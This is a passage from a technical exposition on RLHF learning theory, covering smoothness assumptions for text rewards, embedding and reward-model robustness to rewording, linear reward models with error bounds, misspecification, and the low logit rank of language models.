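The Lipschitz condition depends on how we define the distance between responses. If any two different responses are at distance 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the condition holds with L = 1, but it constrains the rewards no more than the assumption of unrelated arms does. If we instead define the distance as the difference between the two responses' rewards, the condition also holds, but the learner can't compute the distance without already knowing the rewards. A useful distance must be computable from the text, and responses that are close together must earn similar rewards.

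The distance between texts can be a poor guide to their rewards in two ways. If close texts have very different rewards, the Lipschitz condition, which says that rewards differ by at most L times the distance, is false or true only for a large L. If distant texts have equal rewards, the condition still holds, but the learner has to rediscover the same good answer in every region that contains a paraphrase of it.

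Edit distance, the number of tokens or characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, has both problems. In a program, changing "i < n" to "i <= n" can make a loop run past the end of a list and crash code that had passed every test. If even one such edit takes the reward from 1 to 0, L must be at least 1. But any two different texts are at least one edit apart, so with L = 1 the condition allows every pair of responses to differ by the full range of the reward, and it rules nothing out. Dividing the distance by the length of the text doesn't help, because L has to grow by the same factor.

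Texts with similar meanings can differ widely in wording. A Spanish translation of a good English answer shares hardly any words with it, and paraphrases within one language can be nearly as far apart. In *PTEB* (2025), a test of embedding models on reworded text, a language model wrote paraphrases that stayed close in meaning to the originals but had an average edit distance of 0.81 from them, where 0 means identical.

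### Embedding distance

Embeddings should do better, because developers train them to place texts with related meanings near each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested this measure on pairs of instructions. One instruction, about trial participants who report chest tightness, begins "Withhold the study drug". Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" left the cosine similarity at 0.9608. For vectors of length 1, this is a distance of √(2 − 2 · 0.9608) = 0.28. If the safe instruction earns 1 and the dangerous one earns 0, L must be at least 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Since the number of rounds needed for a given average regret grows in proportion to L^d, this pair alone raises that number at d = 20 from 10^22 to about 10^33.

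The pair comes from a test of a "drift guard", a deployed program that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and is meant to raise an alarm if their similarity is below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, while those of 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. The similarity scores were even worse at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should" than at detecting negation.

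*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example, using a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave an embedding similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the harmless change moved the embedding further than the negation did.

Frias traces this to how people write. People can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but they often change nearly every word when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, the natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. Across nine encoder set-ups and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons.

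Frias then separated wording from meaning by writing variants of each sentence with the same or the opposite meaning and with high or low word overlap. When overlap was equally high, the best two encoders gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the better embeddings contain information about meaning, although the sample was small, with ten pairs for each combination in each of two tasks. But responses sampled from a language model differ in wording and meaning at once, and the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of them, not only those with equal overlap.

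Older encoders also varied a lot in how they handled negation. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or a stray article into sentences. A Dutch model from 2019 separated the two kinds of change almost perfectly on short descriptions of skills. FastText, from 2016, placed the negated sentences closer to the originals than it placed those with a stray article.

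One can try to train a better distance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses sets of three sentences such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school", and trains the encoder to keep the second near the first and push the third away. This kind of training may make dense retrieval generalize less well, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) indicates. That paper deals with near-identical sentences that differ in who does what to whom, which noun an adjective describes, or what a "not" applies to.

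Correctness is harder for an encoder to represent than negation. An encoder could place all the valid proofs of a theorem together, and all the subtly broken ones elsewhere, only if it could check proofs. Such an encoder would already contain most of the reward function the learner was supposed to discover.

### Reward models and reworded text

These examples concern the true reward, which should change when the meaning reverses and barely change when only the wording does. In RLHF, however, the language model trains against a reward model, a different function with its own jumps in score between similar texts.

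In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) looked for such jumps. They took pairs of a better and a worse response from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and altered them in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets code, mathematics and safety. The researchers tested seven classifier reward models, which give each response a score, and three generative ones, which read both responses and pick one. These models were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, so the results are partly out of date.

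One of the classifiers, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, ranked 92% of pairs correctly without the extra spaces and 91% with them. Deleting a random word from the prompt and from each response lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered it from 91% to 75%.

The changes that exploited patterns in the test data reduced accuracy the most. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one after the heading "# Answer". Swapping these two formats lowered the same model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of incorrect code, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%. The format swap had almost no effect on InternLM2-20B, though.

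Ranking accuracy measures smoothness only indirectly, but a ranking can flip only if at least one of the two scores moves by at least half the original gap between them. Wu and colleagues also found that scores often moved a great deal when the ranking stayed the same.

They then trained a reward model to be more stable. For each response y they generated a paraphrase ỹ and added the penalty

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

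to the training loss, with α = 10. This imposes a form of smoothness on the reward model, with a text and its paraphrase treated as the same point. The table compares the resulting model with one trained without the penalty.

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy, without → with penalty | Accuracy after alterations, without → with penalty | Fall in points, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
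| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The falls shrank in every part, but some of the improvement comes from a lower starting point, and on safety the penalized model was worse both before and after the alterations. On Chat Hard, the fall due to paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, even though the model had trained on paraphrases. Nearly all the gain there came from alterations it hadn't trained on. The penalty also helped when Wu and colleagues used the reward models to select responses or train on them, and an AI judge preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

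This penalty makes texts with the same meaning score alike, but it doesn't make a text with the opposite meaning score differently. A reward model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty. RM-Bench, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes, tests for this problem by checking whether reward models detect small errors inserted into responses or favor more polished writing.

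### Newer reward models

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 26 reward models, some released in 2025, on questions from RM-Bench. They applied ten kinds of alteration and measured how much each reduced a model's confidence in the preferred response, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability implied by its rewards. They judged that 21 of the 26 models failed on the chat questions. Translating responses and replacing words with synonyms did the most harm. Translation lowered the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer relative of the model above, by 0.55 standard deviations on average, but making responses longer or more heavily formatted didn't lower it.

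The reward models were much more stable under rewording on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. We would expect almost the opposite pattern in the true reward, since a single character matters most in mathematics and code. A reward model can therefore be stable in a subject where the true reward has many jumps, so its stability tells us little about whether the true reward satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

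Instability in the reward model also seems to affect the language model trained on it. Zang and colleagues trained two language models against each of ten of the reward models, one with ordinary prompts and responses and one with altered ones. The less stable the reward model, the worse the language model trained with altered text did compared with the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

As with DDMC, averages can hide large violations, so searching for the worst rewordings is a more direct test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports such a search on two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The search reversed 38% to 41% of the initially correct preferences on harmlessness questions from HH-RLHF, and 63% to 64% on TruthfulQA, where the models had initially ranked fewer than 30% of the pairs correctly. A language model reworded the texts under instructions to keep their meaning,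 but in one printed example it also made a sympathetic reply noticeably breezier. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable responses to a change of tone.

A learner that generalizes between prompts also needs similar prompts to lead to similar rewards. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), using models that score recordings of a robot from 1 to 5 for progress towards a written goal. They kept the recording fixed and reworded the goal. When they used synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave 15% of recordings both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5), depending on the wording. This rose to 30% when the rewording switched between describing the action and describing its result. Two smaller models trained to score robots gave contradictory scores to 3% to 11% of recordings. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably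 more consistent.

### Where smoothness is plausible

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) calls the assumption of one constant L everywhere "crude and limiting", because in real problems the reward changes faster in some places than in others and often jumps. The paper also offers a benchmark that averages over nearby actions and needs no smoothness. Nobody knows L for text, and having to adapt to an unknown L increases regret. For actions on a line, the paper shows that the best regret rises from order T^(2/3)·L^(1/3) to order T^(2/3)·√L.

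A weaker, more plausible assumption is that the reward is the sum of a smooth part, which depends on things like topic, tone and style, and an irregular part that stays between −ε and ε. The learner can then use the same regions as before. The representative nearest the best response is worse than it by at most Lδ + 2ε, so the irregular part adds at most 2ε to the regret per round.

For "Write a birthday message to my aunt", ε may be small. Changing "lovely" to "wonderful" hardly matters, and two messages that are about equally warm and formal will probably please her about equally. If only warmth and formality mattered, d would be 2, and it would take about 10^4 rounds to reach an average regret of about 0.1 plus 2ε. A popular service could collect that many ratings. For "What is 17 × 24?", the irregular part is nearly the whole reward, so the bound is useless. Many requests combine the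 two. In an answer to a medical question, the reward may vary smoothly with how kind the tone is but jump when the dose changes.

A common version of Bayesian optimization makes a related assumption. It treats the reward as a random function whose values at nearby points are correlated, and uses the ratings so far to predict the rest. With embeddings like those in Frias's drift guard, a high rating for "Withhold the study drug" would also raise the prediction for "Administer the study drug". The method would be better suited to the birthday message, as long as distance reflected warmth and formality rather than shared words.

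## Rewards that are linear in a feature vector

If a learner assumes only that the reward function is smooth, the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. A linear function is much easier to learn. If profit is linear in price, a shopkeeper who knows the profit at two prices can work it out at every other price. In d dimensions, about d well-chosen observations are enough.

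Let φ(x, y) be a feature map, a function that turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers. Linear realizability is the assumption that for every prompt and response,

r*(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩ = θ*_1·φ_1(x, y) + … + θ*_d·φ_d(x, y).

The learner knows φ in advance and has to find only the weights θ*. For the birthday message to an aunt, the features might be warmth and formality, and the reward might be 0.8 times the warmth minus 0.3 times the formality. With only these two features, extra warmth either always helps or always hurts. If the aunt likes moderate warmth best, the feature vector must also include the square of the warmth. The reward is linear in the weights, but the features can be any function of the text, including the output of a neural network.

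Theorists usually assume that the feature vector is computed by a language model with its last layer removed. For a model like Llama-3-8B, the vector has dimension d = 4,096, so there are 4,096 unknown weights to estimate instead of 10^2500 unknown rewards. The same weights apply to every prompt.

Unrelated arms are a special case of the linear model. If each of K responses has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, any reward function is linear in those features. But the number of features, d, then equals K, so learning is no easier than with unrelated arms. Linearity therefore helps only if a fairly short list of features, chosen in advance, is enough to determine the reward.

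### Estimating the weights from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how well one can learn the weights from a fixed batch of n comparisons. Let z_i be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus the features of the other one. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that minimises

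Σ_i −log σ(⟨θ, z_i⟩)

among all vectors of length at most B. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that only the final weights can change.

The error bound uses a norm that depends on the data. Define the matrix Σ_D = (1/n)·Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ and write ‖v‖_Σ for √(vᵀΣ_D v). Then

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n)·Σ_i ⟨θ̂ − θ*, z_i⟩²,

which is the average squared error in the estimated reward difference, taken over the pairs that people actually compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

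‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number added to the diagonal of Σ_D to make the matrix invertible. The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the model allows. If feature vectors have length at most L, the proof gives γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). A small γ means that some responses could be so much better than others that people would nearly always choose them, and then we learn little from their choices about how much better those responses are.

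With L = B = 1, 1/γ is about 9.5. If d = 4,096 and we ignore C, λ and δ, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 37 million comparisons.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows how to reduce this number if most of the weights are zero. In general, the best achievable squared error is of order d/n. If only k weights are non-zero, it falls to order k·log(d/k)/n, even if we don't know which ones. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, k·log(d/k) is about 185. The estimator that reaches the k·log(d/k)/n rate is infeasible because it searches through every set of k features. A standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights comes close under some further conditions.

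### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

A small error in this norm doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses (a third feature, which is zero for all of them, is left out here):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 and 0.1, and D is the best response. People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C only once. Since B is worse than C by 1, B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, the estimate of the first weight is positive. A then appears better than D, and B better than C, so a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward chooses A or B and loses at least 1.

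Further comparisons of A with B don't correct the mistake about the first weight, because the two responses differ only in the second feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss of this greedy policy stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1. Yet the estimate satisfies the error bound, because the mistake affects only one of the n comparisons and almost disappears from the average.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest value that is still plausible given the data. Write φ_π for the average features of the responses that policy π produces, and f for the right-hand side of the error bound. The pessimistic value of π is

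⟨θ̂, φ_π − v⟩ − f·√((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)^(−1)(φ_π − v)).

The vector v is a baseline, such as the most common features in the data. One can subtract it because comparisons measure only differences. The second term penalizes features that the comparisons covered poorly. In the example, with v = 0, the penalty for D shrinks like 1/√n as the data grow. The penalty for A doesn't shrink, because the share of comparisons that give information about the first weight falls as fast as f² does.

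The policy with the highest pessimistic value falls short of the best policy by at most order √(d/(γ²n)) times the square-root term above, evaluated for the best policy. The data therefore have to cover the features of the best policy's responses, but not those of every other policy. No method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also see their result as a reason for penalties that keep a language model near its starting point, where the comparisons are more informative.

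In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried a practical version of pessimism. They used a small Llama model to generate up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, and kept the answer with the highest reward-model score. With more answers to choose from, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512, as the selection increasingly favoured answers that the reward model overrated. They then trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from each score. This raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

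On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model alone reached 1.7% with 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%. Ignoring the reward model and picking a typical answer worked better here, which isn't what the linear theory would suggest. Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about their method for a simplified setting with a linear reward.

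### What a linear last layer establishes

A typical reward model computes an internal vector h(x, y) and outputs ⟨w, h(x, y)⟩, so its output is linear in h by construction. The theorems of the linear theory apply only if the true reward is linear in features that the learner fixed before seeing any comparisons, so the linearity of the model's output is not enough for them to apply.

Ordinary training changes h along with w. Zhu and colleagues note that this happened in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, but they hold the features fixed for simplicity. If training also fits the features to the comparisons, the d final weights are no longer the only unknowns, and the proof of the error bound no longer applies.

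Freezing h doesn't solve the problem by itself. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, assume linear rewards for two groups of people whose preferences may conflict. In a note on the scope of their assumptions, they write that "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability". A regression will return the best weight for any feature, even the number of commas in a response, whether or not anyone cares about commas.

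Some feature map always makes the reward linear, because the reward itself can be the only feature, with d = 1 and a weight of 1. So the claim that rewards are linear in some features has no content until somebody names the features, and the claim that they are linear in a particular model's features could easily be false.

If the reward is linear in the features, two changes to a text that shift the features by the same vector must change the reward by the same amount, whatever the weights are. For example, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" is dangerous for a patient with chest tightness but may be right for a patient who feels well. If the change shifts the features in the same way for both patients, no choice of weights can make it lower the reward for the first patient and raise it for the second. The feature map therefore has to represent whether the instruction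 suits the patient.

Recent theory still relies on the assumption that rewards are linear. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, call it widely used and adopt it. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They criticise earlier theory for needing a coverage of the feature space that high-dimensional data rarely provide. For their own analysis of limited coverage, they assume that the feature vectors of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent. But a d-dimensional space can contain at most d linearly independent vectors, so with d = 4,096 each prompt could have at most 4,096 possible responses. For any one prompt, every reward function on linearly independent vectors is linear, so here too the assumption of linear rewards is easy to satisfy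 only because there are so few responses.

### If fine-tuning hardly moves the network

There is another way in which a whole neural network, not just its last layer, could behave linearly. Let θ_0 be the parameters of the pretrained network and r_θ(x, y) its output with parameters θ. For parameters close to θ_0,

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ0(x, y) + ⟨θ − θ_0, ∇r_θ0(x, y)⟩.

The gradient ∇r_θ0(x, y) lists how fast the output changes as one adjusts each parameter. It depends only on the pretrained network, so it is a feature map that exists before the preference data do. If the approximation holds throughout fine-tuning, the network is in the "lazy" or kernel regime. (A kernel is a measure of similarity between inputs, in this case the inner product of their gradients.)

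Even if this is true, it describes the network and not people's preferences, so the true reward might still not be linear in the gradients. The gradients also give one feature per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters, a bound that grows with d/n is useless unless the gradients vary mainly in far fewer directions.

One argument for the lazy regime is that, with suitable scaling, the approximation becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide. Another is that a pretrained model plausibly needs only small changes to learn a preference. Zhu and colleagues expect the features to change slowly in practice, and list confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem.

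Their own theorem for nonlinear rewards shows why a slow change may not be enough. Let α_1 be the largest possible length of the gradient and α_2 the largest curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself can change. The error bound then has an extra term under the square root,

(α_2/γ + α_1α_2B)·B²,

which doesn't shrink as n grows. If we measure parameters from θ_0, B is the distance that fine-tuning may move them. For small B, the leftover error is about B·√(α_2/γ), up to the constant C. But moving the parameters by B can change the reward by at most α_1B. Both quantities shrink in proportion to B, so the leftover error remains the same fraction of what the network could have learned. For the bound to be useful, the curvature must be small compared with the gradient, however little the parameters move. (The bound may be loose, of course, and fine-tuning might behave better than it suggests.)

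A direct test would fit a linear model to the gradients of a pretrained network and compare it with ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments that freeze the network and train only a last layer are inconclusive, because the gradients contain far more features than one layer does.

### Rewards that are only nearly linear

A reward is unlikely to be exactly linear, but some linear function may come within ε of it for every response, where ε is the misspecification. In the previous section, where the learner tried a representative in every region, an irregular part of size ε added at most 2ε to the loss per round. A linear learner tries few responses and extrapolates to the rest, which can magnify the error.

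Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, calculated by how much. In their basic problem, the learner picks responses and observes their rewards without noise. For any feature map, it can find a response whose reward is within δ of the best, for any

δ > 2ε·(1 + √(2d)),

after trying at most 4d·log log d + 16 responses. The learner tries a carefully chosen set of responses that spans the feature space, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the response with the highest estimate.

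With d = 4,096, √d is 64. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.02, then ε√d is 1.28, more than the whole range of the reward. The exact expression gives 3.66. So even after about 35,000 noiseless trials, the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a response within 0.1 of the best, ε would have to be below about 0.0005.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a limit on what any learner can do. For every δ greater than ε, there are feature maps for which finding a response within δ of the best takes at least

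(1/2)·exp(((d − 1)/8)·(ε/δ)²)

trials on average. The reason is that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Give each response one of these vectors, and let a single hidden response earn δ while all others earn 0. The linear function that points along the hidden response's vector predicts δ for it and almost 0 for the rest. The needle in a haystack is therefore within ε of being linear, and the features don't help the learner to find it.

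For ε = 0.02 and d = 4,096, getting within 0.05 of the best response can take about 10^35 trials, and getting within 0.1 can take 390 million. For a shortfall of 0.5, the formula gives about one trial, so it doesn't rule out reaching that level quickly. The guarantee is therefore empty when ε√d exceeds the range, but the learner need not lose everything. With noisy rewards, the upper bound on regret over n rounds contains a term of order εn√d·log n, which more data can't remove. The corresponding lower bound for a million rounds is about 6ε per round, or 0.12, which is a serious loss but much less than ε√d, or 64ε.

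These lower bounds describe the worst feature maps. For other maps, the error depends on how far the learner has to extrapolate. Let λ_q be the largest factor by which a linear function can be bigger on an untried response than on all the tried ones, when the q tried responses are chosen to make this factor as small as possible. The learner can estimate every reward to within about ε(1 + 2λ_q). If the features of every response are a weighted average of the features of the tried ones, λ_q is 1, so the estimates are accurate to 3ε and the response with the highest estimate is within 6ε of the best. For ε = 0.02 that is 0.12, whatever the dimension, but the learner may have to try many more than d responses.

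The √d also disappears if we judge the learner by its average error on responses like those in its data. The average squared error is then of order d/n + ε², as in ordinary prediction. This measure suits a reward model that only ranks familiar kinds of responses. It is much less reassuring once training starts to push the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highest. A smaller dimension also helps, and if all the feature vectors lie in a subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d.

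Errors in the linear model can do more harm when the prompt changes between rounds. In another example from the same paper, the learner spends the first half of its rounds on contexts that offer only one action, whose features are very small. Errors of size ε in these rewards reverse the signs of both estimated weights. In the second half, the learner chooses between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0, and a standard algorithm for linear bandits picks the one worth 0 every time. This can happen however small ε is, given enough rounds. Lattimore and colleagues fix the algorithm by adding a correction that requires knowing ε.

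Nobody knows ε for text, and because it is a maximum over all responses, one badly represented pair can make it large. Frias's embeddings of the "Withhold" and "Administer" instructions were 0.28 apart. If the weight vector has length 1, a linear reward can differ by at most 0.28 between them. If the true rewards are 1 and 0, the errors on the two instructions must add up to at least 0.72, so ε is at least 0.36. A weight vector of length 3.6 could fit this pair exactly. But with B = 3.6, 1/γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound rises from 9.5 to about 1,340, and the number of comparisons it requires rises about 20,000-fold. A bound that used the fact that rewards stay between 0 and 1 would increase less. A large language model's internal features may also separate the two instructions much better than those embeddings did.

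### Training a linear reward on frozen features

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained rewards that are exactly linear in fixed features, using models that read both images and text. They passed an image and a caption through a frozen Qwen3-VL model, averaged one layer's internal vectors over the caption's tokens, and trained only a weight vector, which had 2,048 entries for the smallest model. The training pairs needed no human labels. Each contained a real caption and an altered copy, for example one that changed a red fence to blue.

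Whether the frozen model matched full training depended on the data. On 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset, training the whole network gave an overall accuracy of 61.3%, 11 points higher than training the weight vector alone, which did about as well as guessing. On the altered captions, the frozen model matched full training. A colour change may be easy to detect from the pretrained features, while predicting the curated preferences seems to require features that the network has yet to learn.

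The choice of layer also mattered. The best layer was never the last, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it beat the last by 5.8 points. Theorists who take φ to be the network without its final layer may therefore be choosing the wrong features. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does use the top layer, on the grounds that it holds the most comprehensive information, but it fits linear classifiers to trained reward models. Preference data had already shaped those features, so success there wouldn't support the theorems' assumption. Even Li and colleagues picked their layer by its accuracy on a labelled benchmark, so they didn't fix the features entirely in advance.

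Some of their other results show that a good linear fit can mean little. They trained a weight vector to prefer an image's own caption to captions of other images. It reached 99% accuracy on the training data but did worse than the untrained model on the benchmark, because it had learned to rely on length and style. They also trained two weight vectors on separate halves of the altered captions, one with changes that another image model could detect and one with changes that it couldn't. The two vectors had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether captions described things that weren't in the image. If a single linear reward determined the preferences in both halves, and each half covered the features well, the two vectors should have agreed.

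With the largest frozen model, which has 32 billion parameters, the linear reward beat GPT-4o, an older judge from OpenAI released in 2024, by 6.6 points on one benchmark and roughly equalled it on two others. But when Li and colleagues prompted the same Qwen network to compare the responses and write a verdict, it scored 64.6% on one of these benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the linear reward. The network could evidently use information about quality that a weighted sum of one layer's averaged features did not capture.

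## Low-rank structure in a model's own probabilities

Nobody knows whether people's preferences are linear in features that a learner could fix in advance. But a language model's next-token scores are linear in its last layer by design, and researchers have measured a looser form of this linearity over whole passages of text. This looser form might supply the features for a linear reward.

### The softmax bottleneck

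The network turns the text so far into a vector u of d numbers. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector w_z of the same length, and the token's score, or logit, is ⟨w_z, u⟩. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities.

If the logits for n different texts form the rows of a matrix, with one column per token, the matrix has rank at most d. This means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows of the matrix. With d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each row has 100,000 entries but only 4,096 degrees of freedom.

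*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) argued that natural language needs a higher rank than this. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem behind the argument. If a model's hidden dimension d is less than rank(A) − 1, where A is the matrix of true log-probabilities, then the model gives the wrong distribution after at least one text, whatever its parameters.

The premise about natural language now looks doubtful. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in the training data of the Pythia models. Logits of rank 2,560, the hidden dimension of a mid-sized Pythia, fitted these frequencies much better than even the largest trained Pythia did. Izzo fitted each string's vector separately, which isn't possible in a transformer, and leaves open whether the result would hold for many more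 strings. The bottleneck may matter more during training. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a gradient step changes the logit matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2d, but the change that would reduce the loss fastest has a higher rank.

### The extended logit matrix

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure over longer continuations. Their extended logit matrix has a row for every history h, the text so far. It has a column for every pair (f, z), where f is a possible future and z is a token that might come after it. The entry is

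L(h, (f, z)) = log Pr(z | h, f) − (average of log Pr(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′).

Subtracting the average cancels the softmax's nonlinear normalising term. One row gives the next token's logits after any continuation of h, so it contains everything needed to generate text from h.

A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures. Each history then has a d-dimensional vector φ(h), and each entry is the inner product of that vector with another one belonging to the column. For the probability of a complete future, Golowich and colleagues give a simplified version:

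log Pr(f | h) ≈ ⟨φ(h), ψ(f)⟩.

If h is a prompt and f a response, this gives the response a single vector ψ(f). The simplification ignores each token's normalising term, and small errors at each token can add up over a long response.

The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that the extended matrix has low rank. Suppose the logits after h and f are c(h, f)·w, where w is a fixed vector and c(h, f) is a number. The next-token matrix has rank 1 whatever function c is. Let c be 1 if f repeats h exactly and 0 otherwise, and use the same 1,000 texts as histories and as futures. Each row then has its non-zero entries in different columns from every other row, so no row is a weighted sum of the others, and the extended matrix has rank 1,000.

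### How low the rank is

The full matrix is exponentially large, so Golowich and colleagues sampled from it. For their main measurements, they used up to 10,000 histories and up to 10,000 futures, all fragments of Wikipedia text up to 200 characters long. For each future, they kept the 50 tokens most likely to follow it. They tested five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of which, Mamba, is not a transformer.

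They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure the sizes of its components, from largest to smallest. The best approximation of rank r keeps the first r components. The i-th singular value was roughly C·i^(−α), with α ≈ 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices. α was about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training.

The value 1/2 matters because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the remaining squared singular values, or about

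C²·Σ_{i>r} i^(−2α).

If α is above 1/2, this sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, and the error relative to the whole matrix is of order r^(1/2 − α). Any given relative error can therefore be achieved with a fixed rank, whatever the size of the matrix. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and a small relative error requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix, which is exponential in the length of the text.

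But 0.536 is only just above the threshold of 1/2. The error falls as r^(−0.036), so on a very large matrix, halving it requires a rank about 230 million times higher. The fixed rank exists in theory but may be far too large to use. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tends to drop slightly as the matrices grow, perhaps because a small hump in the first few singular values matters less in larger matrices. If the exponent fell below 1/2 for larger matrices, no fixed rank would be enough.

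They got more encouraging results when they compared probabilities rather than raw logits. The average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and the approximation's fell as a power law in the rank, from rank 5 to 500. The power law hardly changed when they used a matrix with a sixteenth of the entries, but the untrained model showed no such consistency.

However, each history came from a different document than each future, so all these entries describe mismatched text, such as the start of an article about an airfield followed by a fragment about a U-boat. Golowich and colleagues' generation experiment is closer to the normal case, where a response fits its prompt. They wrote a new history's row as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other histories. To continue the new history, they used the same weights to sum the logits that OLMo-1b produced after those other histories.

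For a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, this method generated text that named an owner and said the station "is currently simulcasting KXLP". Over 15 tokens, which is still a very short response, the method stayed closer to OLMo-1b's own distributions than OLMo-1b did when it could see only the last five tokens. Weights fitted to the next token alone worked well for one token and then became inaccurate, so the structure over longer futures is real and useful.

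### Why low rank doesn't make a model easy to learn

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model with exact logit rank d is equivalent to a simple recurrent network, a time-varying input-switched affine network. Its memory is a state x_t of d numbers. It draws token z_t from softmax(B_t·x_(t−1)) and then updates the state to

x_t = A_(z_t, t)·x_(t−1),

where the matrix A depends on the token and its position. Following a fixed future multiplies the state by fixed matrices, so all later logits are linear in the d numbers stored after the history, and the rank is at most d. Conversely, if the rank is d, one can express any history as a weighted sum of d basis histories and use the weights as the state.

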